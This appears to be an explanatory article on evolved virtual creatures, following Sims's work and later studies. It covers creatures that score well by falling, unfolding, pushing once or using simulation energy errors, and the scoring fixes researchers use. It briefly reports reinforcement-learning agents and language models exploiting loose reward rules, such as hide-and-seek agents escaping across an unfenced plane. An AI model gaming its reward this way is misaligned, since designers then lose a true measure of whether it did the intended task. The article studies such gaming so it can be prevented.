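# How evolved virtual creatures exploit their simulations, and how researchers stop them

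## How virtual creatures are evolved and scored

A virtual creature is a simulated body with a controller, the program or network that drives its joints or muscles. Researchers usually produce both the body and the controller by artificial evolution. A computer generates a population of random creatures, tests each one at a task such as walking or swimming, keeps those that do best and replaces the rest with altered copies of them. After dozens of rounds, the population often contains creatures that move well, in ways nobody designed. The technique draws on computer graphics, robotics and artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media.

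The most famous evolved virtual creatures are the block creatures that Karl Sims made while working at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. His four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows them swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and competing for a green cube. Some look much like animals, such as the water snakes that move in waves and the swimmers with rows of matching flippers. Others move by wagging one appendage in the air, which rocks the rest of the body forward.

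Sims also evolved creatures that scored well without doing what he wanted. Some fell over instead of walking, and some gained energy from errors in the simulated physics. Researchers who extended his work had the same problem, and a fair part of the work in this field is anticipating such creatures, detecting them and preventing them from evolving. This section starts with his system because most later ones are variations on it.

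### One turn of the cycle

Each creature begins as a genotype, a coded description from which the program grows a body and a controller. The program then simulates the creature in a virtual world, for about ten seconds of simulated time in Sims's experiments. A fitness function turns the creature's behaviour into a single score. The swimming score was essentially speed through the water, the walking score was speed over the ground, and the jumping score was the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached. Creatures meant to follow a light went through several trials with the light in different places, and their score was their average speed towards it.

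Sims generated the first creatures at random, and most of them presumably did not move. He typically used populations of 300 and let one fifth, or 60 creatures, survive into the next generation. Their offspring filled the other 240 places, and the highest scorers had the most offspring. About four in ten offspring were mutated copies of a single parent, and the rest combined two parents' genotypes. In a crossover, the program copied from one parent and switched partway to the other, while in a graft it attached part of one parent's genotype to the other's. Most mutations changed a number, such as the length of a block, by a small random amount, but some added a part or rewired a connection.

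Karl Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a Connection Machine CM-5 with 32 processors, one of which handled selection and breeding while the others simulated creatures. Testing 300 creatures in each of 100 generations took 30,000 trials, or about 83 hours of simulated time. Most trials ran at close to real time, so 31 processors would need a little under three hours, which is consistent with the actual run time.

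The program screened out some creatures before and during the trials. It gave a score of zero to those with too many parts and those whose overlapping parts could not be separated. It also cut short the trials of creatures that stood still or were clearly losing. No person watched the 30,000 trials, since, as Sims remarked, that would take too much patience. The score alone decided which creatures bred, and Sims looked at the most successful ones after a run was over.

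### A genotype for body and controller together

Sims wrote his genotypes as directed graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by arrows. Each node specifies a block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. An arrow from one node to another attaches the second block to the first, at a position, angle and scale specified by the arrow. Two arrows to the same node produce two copies of its block. An arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of copies, up to a limit set in the node.

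Suppose a trunk node has two arrows to a leg node, and the leg node points to itself with a limit of three. The creature that grows from this graph has a trunk and two legs of three segments each. All six segments come from the same leg node, so a mutation that lengthens the node lengthens all six. The creature's parts, their shapes and the way they join make up its morphology.

The controller is a second graph nested inside the first. Its sensors measure joint angle, contact and, where the task calls for it, light. Its neurons are small calculating units that add, compare, store values or oscillate (Sims allowed 23 functions), and its effectors turn signals into forces at the joints. Most of these elements sit inside the node for the body part they serve, so a mutation that adds a third leg also adds working sensors, neurons and effectors for that leg. A few neurons belong to no particular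 part and can coordinate the whole body.

In *The Power of Simulation*, an essay on the creatures, English professor Hayles points out that these modules have a second benefit because they preserve some structure through each round of mutation. If every element could change independently, the variation would soon become chaotic.

Other systems keep the controller separate from the body. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) applies the same evolutionary cycle to voxel robots, which are soft simulated bodies made of small deformable cubes, or squares in Evogym, the two-dimensional simulator it uses. Each individual pairs a body with a neural network of 1,417 parameters, and a mutation alters either the network or a single voxel of the body. After a body mutation, the unchanged network has to control the new body, whereas a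 single mutation could give one of Sims's creatures both a limb and the means of moving it.

Evolving the body also means more can go wrong. If an engineer fixes a robot's shape and evolves only its controller, the robot can't become ten times as tall. Sims's system could change a creature's height, number of limbs and wiring within one run, so it could produce an absurd body if the score happened to favour one.

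### One step of the simulated world

A simulator cannot compute motion continuously, so it calculates the creature's state at a series of closely spaced moments. The interval between two successive moments is the time step. Sims's simulator took one to five steps for each thirtieth of a second, or 300 to 1,500 steps in a ten-second trial.

1. **Muscle forces.** The controller reads the sensors and computes a force for each joint. Sims ran the controller twice per time step, so that signals could pass through several neurons without much delay. He also capped each muscle's strength in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it joins. If a creature doubles in every dimension, its muscles become four times as strong and its body eight times as heavy, much as in nature.
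2. **Accelerations.** For one loose block, acceleration is force divided by mass. In a jointed body every block pulls on its neighbours, so the program has to solve for all of them together. Sims used a method by the roboticist Roy Featherstone whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of parts.
3. **Integration.** The integrator is the numerical method that turns accelerations into new velocities and positions. The simplest version adds acceleration × time step to the velocity, and velocity × time step to the position, as if neither changed during the step. They do change, so the answer is slightly off. Sims's papers describe a more careful integrator, a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which samples the motion several times within a step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size to suit.
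4. **Collision detection.** The program checks whether any block now overlaps another block or the ground. Such an overlap is a penetration. Some penetration is almost unavoidable, because a foot can be above the floor at one step and below it at the next. When the overlap was too deep, Sims's program went back and took a shorter step.
5. **Collision response.** The program pushes the overlapping solids apart. Sims used an instantaneous impulse for fast impacts and a spring-like force for slow ones. Many later physics engines leave this work to a constraint solver, the component that finds the forces needed to keep solids apart and joints together.

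For swimming, Sims switched gravity off and added drag from water that the simulation treated as motionless. The drag on each exposed surface was proportional to its area and to its speed perpendicular to the surface.

Physics simulations are approximate, and their numerical errors can create spurious energy, meaning mechanical energy that no muscle or motor supplied. A human animator might never notice, because these errors are small in ordinary motion. Sims warned in both of his 1994 papers that energy leaks from bugs, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He considered this an amusing but lazy way to debug a physics program, and doubted that it was the most practical.

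### Loopholes in the score and errors in the physics

An exploit is a high-scoring strategy that defeats the experimenter's purpose by relying on a scoring loophole or a physics error. A scoring loophole is a gap in the fitness function that rewards unwanted behaviour even when the physics is right. For example, if the function rewards speed over the ground, a tall, rigid creature can score by toppling over, because gravity gives it real speed. A physics error is a simulated effect that could not happen in the world being modelled. Some of Sims's early swimmers twitched small body parts and sped through the water on energy that the simulation wrongly created.

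One way to tell the two apart is to imagine running the same creature under the same scoring rule in a simulator with perfect physics. The falling creature would still get its score, so a better integrator wouldn't stop it, but the twitching swimmer would lose its advantage. A researcher can't tell from a suspiciously high score alone whether to fix the scoring rule or the physics code.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) sort their cases along much the same line, separating "misspecified fitness functions" from exploited software or hardware bugs. In *AI Finds A Way*, which covers machine learning in general, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly separate flawed reward signals from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but they call the boundary fuzzy. In one of their cases, a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless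 plane, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers responded by fencing the plane and adding a penalty for leaving it, so Dharna and colleagues say the case could have gone under either heading. Their sorting depends partly on which repair the researchers chose. Under the perfect-physics test, the case is more clearly a loophole, since running away across an infinite plane breaks no law of motion.

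The test is hard to apply to some deliberate simplifications, though, such as water that never moves. A creature that swims well in such water might swim badly in a pond. Whether the simplification counts as a physics error depends on what the experimenter meant to model. Still water is good enough for an animated film, but if the experimenter means to build the swimmer, it adds to the reality gap, the loss of performance when a design moves from the simulator to the real world.

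The other half of the definition also depends on purpose. Sims counted any movement over land as "walking", so a creature that rocked itself along by wagging an appendage was a success. If he had wanted creatures that used legs, it would have been a problem. Hayles notes that Sims writes of encouraging "interesting" evolutions and preventing "inelegant" ones. She argues that the designer's intentions are implicit in the scoring rule and become explicit when he steps in to change it. That seems right, because the code contains the rule but not its purpose, so nobody can identify a scoring loophole from the code alone.

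### Why selection keeps exploits

The creatures have no access to the fitness function. Mutation alters genotypes at random, and the program copies the ones with high scores. In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, Sims said that evolutionary algorithms try things at random, get feedback from selection, and build on the result. People who watch the creatures still tend to see effort and cunning in them. Hayles describes audiences who cheer the winners and urge on the losers, including viewers who know they are watching a program's output. The language of the field encourages this. Sims himself captioned his outtakes as "unexpected methods of cheating", although cheating requires some grasp of the rule and nothing in the system has any.

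Selection can spread an exploit quickly. Sixty survivors produce 240 offspring, an average of four each, so an average survivor and its offspring make five creatures. If one creature's genotype contains an exploit and every copy inherits it, the exploit is in five creatures after one generation, 25 after two and 125 after three, which is more than twice the number of places for survivors. Mutation and crossover will break the exploit in some copies, but a creature with an unusually high score also gets more than four offspring. An exploit that appears by accident in generation 10 can be the normal way of moving by generation 15.

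An accidental advantage can be small at first because survival depends on rank. A creature that leans slightly and gains a little speed as it tips over can outrank one that does nothing. Its taller descendants gain more speed and have more offspring. Creatures can come to exploit a numerical error just as gradually. If a slight twitch produces a slight push, a quicker twitch may produce a larger one. At every stage, the program treats speed from a bug the same as speed from a good gait.

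Evolution also often finds exploits early because they are simple. Walking requires limbs of suitable proportions and muscles that fire in a workable order, while falling over only requires a tall body. Lehman and colleagues observe more generally that a loophole in the measure is often easier to reach than the outcome the experimenter intended.

Even so, Sims's "inevitably" is probably too strong. He reported that separate runs often settled on completely different ways of moving, and that the creatures within one run tended to grow alike. A run that settles early on a workable inchworm gait may never produce the odd posture that triggers a particular bug. But experimenters do many runs, and with enough of them, a fault is likely to turn up in at least one if a random creature can stumble on it and exploiting it scores higher than moving legitimately.

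### Where the accounts come from

The evidence is mostly testimony. Sims's two 1994 papers, one on creatures evolved for set tasks and the other on creatures that compete, describe the system's design and settings but give little detail about what went wrong. Sims mentions falling creatures mainly when explaining the measures against them, and he warns about energy leaks without giving an example. Some of the failures can be seen in a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers" on the page for his video.

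A fuller account appeared in 2018, in an anthology by Lehman and colleagues. They asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for first-hand anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 people. Sims is a co-author, so the sections on his creatures carry more weight than a retelling would. But he was recalling work from more than two decades earlier, and one detail does not match his papers. The anthology attributes the twitching swimmers to the simple Euler method, the crude integration described above, while the papers mention only Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg. According to the anthology, the simulator "first used" Euler, so the most likely explanation is that Sims replaced it before he published. If so, the papers describe the system after its repairs, and anyone who read only them would underestimate how many it had needed. Hayles reports another exploit,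 not mentioned in either paper, in which creatures moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles.

A collection of this kind can show that an exploit happened and often how it worked, but it can't show how common exploits are, because people sent in their best stories, the editors picked the best of those, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the intended and the actual target of selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners and isn't based on a count.

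The sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, appeared in August 2026 and shares two organisers with the earlier anthology, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune. Most of its 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, concern reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) or large language models. Evolved bodies are only a small part of it. For virtual creatures, it is mainly useful as a comparison, since it shows that programs that learn by quite different methods, in simulators Sims never used, also got high scores from loose rules and faulty physics.

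## Scoring movement: creatures that fall, unfold or push once

The obvious way to score movement is to divide distance covered by time taken. But a creature that lurches once and then lies still can score the same as one that walks steadily for ten seconds. Researchers usually want a creature that could keep going, and many loopholes in movement scores exist because distance alone doesn't show whether it could.

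### Walking: creatures that fall over

Sims's walking score ignored vertical speed, so a creature gained nothing by dropping straight down. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving forwards for longer.

A simple pole shows how much a fall is worth. Suppose the pole is 10 m tall and equally heavy along its length, and its foot grips the ground like a hinge. While the pole stands, its centre of mass is 5 m directly above the foot. Once it has toppled, its centre of mass is 5 m to one side. Over a ten-second trial, that gives an average speed of

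5 m ÷ 10 s = 0.5 m/s.

The program places the creature upright, so its centre of mass starts 5 m off the ground without any muscular effort, and falling turns that height into speed. Under Earth's gravity, a 10 m pole that starts one degree off vertical lands after about 4.3 seconds, and its centre of mass reaches a horizontal speed of about 3.3 m/s on the way down. A pole twice as tall travels twice as far but takes only about 40 per cent longer to land. With the same lean, a pole would have to be more than 50 m tall to take longer than ten seconds to fall.

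Selection can therefore increase the score just by making bodies taller. Under Sims's limits on muscle strength, walking gets harder as a body grows, but falling needs no muscles. The somersaults also help, because a body that rolls over on landing keeps some of its forward motion. A rigid pole hinged at its foot keeps none, since its centre of mass is moving straight down by the time it lands.

Evolved bodies may also grow over generations for reasons other than an exploit. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes evolved modular robots that had to move as far forward as possible in 30 seconds. In preliminary experiments without a size limit, the robots kept growing. The researchers suspect that adding a module disturbs an existing body less than other mutations do, so offspring that gained modules survived more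 often. They capped the size, which also kept the robots practical to build.

How much a creature gains by falling depends on which point of its body the program tracks. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task* (Riley, 2015), a student paper, used this to create a walking task with an adjustable loophole. The robot had two legs and a fixed body, and Riley measured its progress from a point at a chosen height. If the robot falls flat, that point moves forward by roughly its height above the ground, so a fall gains nothing when the point is at the foot and about the robot's full height when it is at the top of the head.

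One task in *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), which designs bodies and controllers together, rewards the forward velocity of the root, the part from which the limbs branch. Over a trial, these velocities add up to the root's net forward movement. A root at the top of a tall body could therefore gain the body's full height by falling forward, twice what the centre of mass of a uniform pole of the same height would gain. The task limits bodies to 14 parts, which also limits their height.

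### The relaxation phase

Sims kept the speed rule but changed the start of the trial. Before scoring, he ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum. An unstable creature falls during this relaxation phase, so the fall does not count towards its score.

Friction has to be off because it lets a falling body travel sideways. A body's centre of mass can start moving sideways only if something outside the body pushes it sideways. Gravity pulls straight down, and flat, frictionless ground pushes straight up, so neither can do this. If the 10 m pole topples on such ground, its foot slides 5 m one way, its top lands 5 m the other way, and its centre of mass sinks straight down to where the foot used to be.

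The muscles have to be off too. Without friction, they couldn't move the centre of mass sideways either, but the creature could use them to hold itself upright until scoring began, then relax them and fall.

The relaxation phase removes only the falls that happen by themselves, because a tall creature can still be stable. A solid block 10 m tall and 1 m wide, standing on its end, would still be standing when the phase ended. A muscle could then tip it over one edge by raising its centre of mass only 2.5 cm, and the fall would carry the centre of mass 5.5 m sideways. Sims didn't report a creature that did this. The walkers he published shuffle, hop, crawl or pull themselves along like inchworms, so the repair evidently worked well enough for his purposes, but he didn't report how many creatures fell before and after it.

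### Penalties and cut-offs for falling

Other researchers keep falls in the trial but penalize them. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes robots assembled from modules that each work as a leg. To find a good starting pose for each robot, the researchers sampled random poses and scored them by the robot's average speed. They applied a penalty of −100 to the score if the robot fell over, so that a pose could not win through speed gained by falling.

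A penalty can also cover posture throughout the trial. *ECo-MoE* (2026) evolves voxel robots, and its Upright Locomotion task adds a second reward term based on the proportion of the body that drops below a set height. A robot that topples early is presumably penalized for as long as it lies there.

Extra scoring terms like these need careful balancing. Each animated walker in *Emergent Morphology* had one body part designated as its head. Some populations swung their heads wildly to shift their centre of mass, or used them as feet, so the experimenter added a reward for holding the head high and penalties for moving it and for knocking it against things. But the movement penalty was proportional to the full length of the head's path, including the distance it travelled as the creature walked. The penalty therefore counts against walking as well as head-swinging, and if it is too heavy, the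 highest-scoring creature is one that stays still. *Emergent Morphology* reports that choosing the weights was "not trivial" and that the right balance depended on the length of the trial, among other things.

Some researchers welcome tumbling creatures, which Sims might have put among his outtakes. In *RoboMoRe* (2025), a large language model proposes both robot bodies and the reward functions for training their controllers, and the final score is the distance travelled. The researchers added reward terms for spinning and bouncing to get robots that roll or jump.

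Many current experiments end the trial when the body drops too low. This can increase the reward for falling if the program averages speed over the shortened trial. Suppose the program stops the toppling pole when its centre of mass is at half its starting height. That happens after about four seconds, when the centre of mass has moved 4.3 m sideways. If the program divides this distance by the full ten seconds, the pole scores 0.43 m/s, a little less than it would without the cut-off. If it divides by the four seconds that the trial lasted, the pole scores about 1.1 m/s, more than twice as much.

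A cut-off for falls can also change which bodies look best, even when no creature is exploiting falls. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train new controllers for 100 bodies that an earlier evolutionary system had produced. The task was to walk forwards on flat ground. They trained each body under three rules: one ended a trial when the torso fell below 20 per cent of its starting height, one ended it at 50 per cent, and one never ended it for a fall. They trained each combination of body and rule three times and scored all 900 controllers in the same test.

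The fall rule changed how the bodies ranked. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between the ranking under the 50 per cent rule and the ranking with no cut-off. If the rule had made no difference, they would have expected about 0.89, allowing for random differences between training runs. The five best bodies under the 20 per cent rule, when retrained under the 50 per cent rule, earned only 49 per cent as much as the five that did best under that rule.

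Part of the problem was that the same threshold affected different bodies differently. Every trial began by dropping the creature from 15 to 25 cm above the floor. If the controller did nothing, 45 of the 100 bodies were below half their starting height one second later. Most controllers learned to land without collapsing, but for 11 bodies the trials under the 50 per cent rule ended within 0.4 seconds on average. The 20 per cent rule was too lenient for the 28 shortest bodies. Their threshold was lower than the height of a torso resting on the floor, so they could lie down without ending the trial. These problems don't fully explain the result, because the correlation was still only about 0.25 when the researchers left out either group.

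These cases show that a rule against falling is itself part of the score, though they were not exploits. Sims's relaxation phase would have let the initial drop finish before any threshold applied, but the experimenter would still have had to choose how low a creature may sink while it walks, for each range of body shapes. Qiu and colleagues also checked for the division problem, because their main score averaged only over the steps before a trial ended. They repeated one of their main comparisons with the full trial length as the divisor and got the same result.

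### Jumping: which part has to leave the ground

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist in Prague, built on Sims's work with a different simulator and tried to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues describe two of his scoring rules. The first was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. This rule produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it sometimes produced a tall tower that scored well without moving because its centre of gravity was already high.

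Krčah then changed the rule to score the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. A tower that stands still scores zero under this rule, because its bottom block never leaves the floor. In the next experiments, some very tall creatures reached almost ten times the height of the earlier jumps, or nearly 70 cm if the comparison is with the 7 cm jumpers. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. The foot had started as the lowest block, so its height counted as the score.

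Sims had measured the greatest height of "the lowest part of the creature". The wording is almost the same as in Krčah's second rule, which chose the lowest block once, at the start, and kept following it. But the most natural reading of Sims's measure is that the program records the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment, and the score is the largest height recorded. When the pole creature's foot is in the air, its head is on or near the ground, so the lowest part is now the head and the score is close to zero.

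The table compares the three rules. The first creature has the size and jump that Krčah reported, and the dimensions of the other two are illustrative.

| Creature | Krčah's first rule: highest centre of gravity | Krčah's second rule: highest position of the block that started lowest | Sims's rule: greatest height of whichever part is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | about 15 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
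| 1 m tower, stands still | 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm top-heavy pole, flips over | more than 35 cm | nearly 70 cm | close to 0 |

A creature can exploit the second rule without moving as the pole creature did. It scores if it can balance on its other parts while raising the part that started lowest, as a dog could by lifting one paw. Under Sims's rule, a creature scores only if all its parts are off the ground at the same time, which is what people usually mean by a jump.

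Even Sims's rule depends on how the trial begins. If he had started his creatures 15 to 25 cm above the floor, as Qiu and colleagues did, each would have scored at least 15 cm without moving, twice the height that Krčah's creatures really jumped. A relaxation phase would prevent that too. Sims also mentions using the average height of the lowest part over the trial instead of its maximum. A single 7 cm jump lasts about a quarter of a second, so it adds very little to a ten-second average, and a creature would have to keep hopping to score well.

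### Swimming: creatures that push once

Without gravity, a swimmer can't score by falling, but it can still score with a single push. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. They found it surprisingly hard to write a good fitness function, even for moving forwards. Their simplest function measured how far the centre of mass moved during the trial. It tended to select swimmers that thrust once, coasted away from the starting point and soon slowed to a halt.

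An example with invented figures shows how such a creature can win. In Taylor and Massey's simulated water, drag increased with the square of speed. A body that starts at speed *v* and coasts against drag of that kind for *t* seconds travels

distance = (1/*k*) × ln(1 + *kvt*),

where *k* measures how strongly the water slows it and ln is the natural logarithm. Let *k* be 1 per metre, and let one push give the creature a speed of 5 m/s. It travels 3.9 m in ten seconds. A creature that paddles steadily at 0.3 m/s travels only 3 m, so it loses, although it is the one that can swim. In a trial of fifty seconds, the paddler would win easily, by 15 m to 5.5 m.

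Sims's swimming rule allowed for this problem by giving more weight to speed late in the trial. The one-push creature averages 0.46 m/s in the first eight seconds and 0.11 m/s in the last two. If the two periods count equally, its score is about 0.29, and the paddler now wins with 0.30.

Taylor and Massey found that a rule of this kind helped somewhat, but their populations still got stuck on one-push creatures fairly often. This may be because a random first generation is unlikely to contain a swimmer as good as the 0.3 m/s paddler in the example. If the best paddler in that generation manages only 0.1 m/s, the one-push creature still scores almost three times as much.

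The late weighting requires the program to measure movement over several short periods, so the experimenter has to choose which direction counts. A creature can do well by swimming in circles if all directions count equally, but if only one counts, a good swimmer that sets off the other way scores badly. Sims favoured straight swimming by using the creature's greatest distance from its starting point.

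*Evolving Flying Machines in Minecraft Using Quality Diversity* (2023) describes machines evolved from Minecraft blocks. The program checked each machine's centre of mass every second and added up the changes, regardless of direction. A machine that shifts one block forwards and one block back, over and over, collects ten blocks' worth of movement in a ten-second trial and ends up where it began. Such machines could score very well without flying away. To deal with this, the researchers set a maximum score for flying and counted the blocks that a machine left behind in the test area.

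### Creatures that unfold

Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures started the trial folded up and then unfolded in one direction. This shifted their centre of mass, which the program counted as travel. If one end of a 10 m chain stays put while the rest unfolds from a tight bundle beside it, the centre of mass moves almost 5 m, about as far as when the pole topples. A relaxation phase wouldn't reliably stop this, because the creature can use its muscles to unfold after scoring starts.

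Taylor and Massey experimented with scoring the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least. Under this rule, a chain that unfolds from an anchored end and a pole that topples about a gripping foot both score nothing, because one part of each stays in place. But the rule would still reward a swimmer that pushes once and coasts, or a creature that somersaults clear of its starting point, because all their parts move. Taylor and Massey don't report how well the rule worked in practice. They concluded that, whichever fitness function they used, there often seemed to be a way to score highly without the behaviour they had hoped for.

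They thought a sufficiently careful rule could presumably detect every unwanted behaviour. But they objected that this would defeat one of their aims, to give the computer a brief description of what they wanted and let it find the creature. Writing a long list of exceptions is closer to designing the creature by hand. They also noted that simple rules sometimes produced good swimmers, including snakes, corkscrews and creatures that kicked with two legs.

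*Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a creature can gain from a single change of shape. It tested voxel robots built on a five-by-five grid, including with a controller that could only set every muscle to the same length and hold it there. The robot could settle, tip or stretch once, and then had to stay still. Across 119 bodies, the median walking score was 0.06, compared with 6.81 when trained neural networks were in control. A typical robot therefore gained less than 1 per cent of its usual score from such a movement. The median would not reveal a few exceptional bodies, though, and a robot five voxels tall can't fall far. Sims's creatures had a limit on their number of parts, but a few long blocks can still make a very tall body.

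The same experiment shows that we can learn little about how a creature moves from its distance score. Two of Zhang's robots scored 10.58 and 10.60 for walking with their trained controllers. When Zhang replaced the controllers with a simple rhythmic wave that used no sensors, one robot kept walking and scored 5.93, while the other barely moved and scored 2.12. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original scores. The order reversed under a different simple rhythm, so the robot that kept walking isn't better in general.

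### How long the trial should last

Longer trials make one-off tricks less rewarding relative to walking. A fall or an unfolding can happen only once and moves the creature at most about the length of its body, while a gait covers more distance the longer it continues. A walker moving at 0.3 m/s needs about 17 seconds to cover the 5 m that the toppling pole covers, so it loses to the pole in a ten-second trial and wins in a twenty-second one.

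Taylor and Massey used trials of 10 to 50 seconds, but however long the trial, they could not be sure that a creature would keep moving after it ended. Longer trials gave them more confidence, but a run with 50-second trials needs five times as much simulated time as one with 10-second trials.

The researchers saved time by stopping unpromising trials early. The program dropped any creature that hadn't moved after a third of the trial. At the halfway point, it also dropped any creature that had covered less than a fifth of the distance that the weakest of the previous generation's top scorers had covered in a full trial. A steady swimmer would have to be very slow to fail this second check, since it has covered half its distance by then. The one-push creature passes both checks easily because it does most of its travelling at the start. A creature that began slowly and sped up might fail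 them, so the shortcut slightly favours the behaviour that the researchers were trying to avoid.

Another approach is to change the time limit as evolution proceeds. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011) gave its creatures 10, 30 or 60 seconds to reach the next piece of food, depending on the stage of evolution. The food matters as much as the time limit, because a creature can't reach one target and then another in a different direction with a single fall unless the targets are within its own length. The drawback is that the task is harder, and most random creatures will fail it completely.

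### How an early trick traps a population

Taylor and Massey found that many populations of swimmers never evolved beyond a single push, even though a creature that pushed twice would have gone further and been favoured by selection. Once one-push creatures had taken over in the first few generations, the population had no easy route to anything better.

A population in this position is at a local optimum, where every small change makes the creature worse, although a large change could make it much better. To push twice, a swimmer has to bring its limb back between strokes, and if the limb returns the way it came, it pushes the body backwards. A mutant whose return stroke is no gentler than its push will probably travel less far than its parent. A mutation that just makes the first push harder improves the score immediately, so the descendants get better and better at pushing once.

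By then, the alternatives have usually died out. In the example above, a poor paddler that swims at 0.1 m/s covers 1 m in ten seconds, while the one-push creature covers 3.9 m. The paddler therefore leaves few or no descendants, though they might have become excellent swimmers. Taylor and Massey copied the top 20 per cent of each generation unchanged into the next, so a harmful mutation couldn't eliminate a successful one-push creature.

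A longer trial also helps more here than late weighting. In fifty seconds, the poor paddler covers 5 m, almost as far as the one-push creature's 5.5 m. During the last ten seconds, the one-push creature drifts at about 0.02 m/s while the paddler still moves at 0.1 m/s. A fifty-second trial with extra weight on the end could keep the paddler's descendants from dying out.

Taylor and Massey also made random controllers in the first generation more likely to contain oscillators, which produce regular waves, so more creatures began with a repeated movement. They tried keeping parts of the population separate so that one trick couldn't spread everywhere at once, but hadn't done enough experiments to say whether it worked. They often looked at a run after a few generations and continued only if something interesting was evolving. Their published swimmers were therefore selected by people as well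 as by the program, and don't show how often an unattended run gets stuck. A more drastic approach is novelty search, which ignores the original goal and rewards any new behaviour. Krčah (2016), in *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots*, found that on certain problems it could keep evolution from getting stuck.

Evolving the body together with the controller makes the traps harder to escape. Suppose a one-push swimmer has an offspring with two well-placed flippers, a body that might be ideal for paddling. The program scores body and controller together, and the controller still pushes only once, so the offspring may well score below its parent and die out before a mutation gives it a controller that suits its body. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* found this kind of failure in voxel robots scored on forward progress. As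 Qiu and colleagues summarise it, the search can undervalue newly mutated bodies and so miss strong ones.

One remedy is to let each new body practise before scoring it, but if the practice is short, the bodies that learn quickly will score best, even if others would eventually move better. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) proposes AdaControl, which monitors whether evolution is favouring quick learners too strongly and gives the bodies just enough training for a fair comparison. With it, a simple genetic algorithm found high-performing and varied soft robots while using up to 80 per cent less computation than exhaustive training. AdaControl doesn't change what the score measures, however, so a body that can learn to fall a long way will still do well if the score rewards falling.

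## Contests and ecologies: loopholes without a fixed target

Every scoring rule described so far measures creatures against a fixed standard, such as metres travelled or height jumped. Once a creature finds a loophole in that standard, its descendants can exploit it for the rest of the run. Contests and simulated ecologies have no such standard. In a contest, a creature's score depends on how its opponent behaves, and in an ecology there may be no score, only survival and reproduction. A loophole might not last in either, because other creatures can evolve to counter it.

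### A contest for a cube

In the contests for the green cube that Sims set up, the cube starts at the centre of the arena with a creature on either side, and each contest lasts eight seconds of simulated time. The program then measures how far each creature is from the cube. If the distances are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first creature's score is

*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂),

and swapping the distances gives the score of the other. If the first creature ends up 0.5 m from the cube and its opponent 1.5 m away, they score 1.5 and 0.5. If the first creature also shoves its opponent back to 4.5 m, its score rises to 1.8. Sims wanted to reward creatures both for reaching the cube and for keeping their opponents away from it.

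The program measures from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on the creature, so one outstretched limb is enough. If both creatures touch the cube, the one that surrounds it more wins. The program estimates this by further reducing a creature's distance if the creature touches the side of the cube opposite its own centre of mass, for example by curling an arm round the cube.

Only the final positions counted, so falling onto the cube was an easy way to win. Suppose both creatures start 2 m from the centre of a cube 0.5 m wide, and one of them is a pole 3 m tall. With a slight lean, the pole topples in about 2.4 seconds and lands across the cube. Its nearest point is then about 0.25 m from the centre, and if its opponent hasn't moved, the pole scores 1.78. Many early opponents would have been that weak, since some species in Sims's runs took many generations to reach the cube.

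In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon rebuilt much of Sims's system and left the first eighth of each 100-second trial unscored to keep walkers from earning distance by falling over. That wouldn't help in the contest for the cube, because although a fallen walker gains no more distance, a creature that has fallen onto the cube is still there at the end.

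Sims also put each creature through a relaxation phase before the contest, as he did with his walkers. He then made each creature start under a plane that sloped up from the ground, away from the cube. The program wedged the creature under this plane, so a taller creature had to start farther from the cube.

If the plane rises at 45 degrees from a line 2 m from the cube, the 3 m pole has to stand 5 m away. When it falls, its top lands on the 2 m line, where a very low creature could have started. The fall only makes up for the extra distance the pole had to start back because of its height, and it earns a draw against a low creature that does nothing. A steeper plane would work less well. At 60 degrees, the pole would stand about 3.7 m away and its top would land 0.7 m from the centre of the cube.

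The plane accounts for a creature's height at the start but not its reach later. A 3 m arm folded into three is only about 1 m tall, so under the 45-degree plane it can start 3 m from the cube and then unfold onto it. Some of Sims's creatures extended arms onto the cube, and others reached out while falling forwards and landed on top of it. Sims listed these among the ways of reaching the cube, along with crawling, rolling and walking. That seems fair, since he had asked for control of the cube, not a particular way of reaching it. Still, falling worked despite both measures when creatures combined it with reaching.

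### What an opponent can punish

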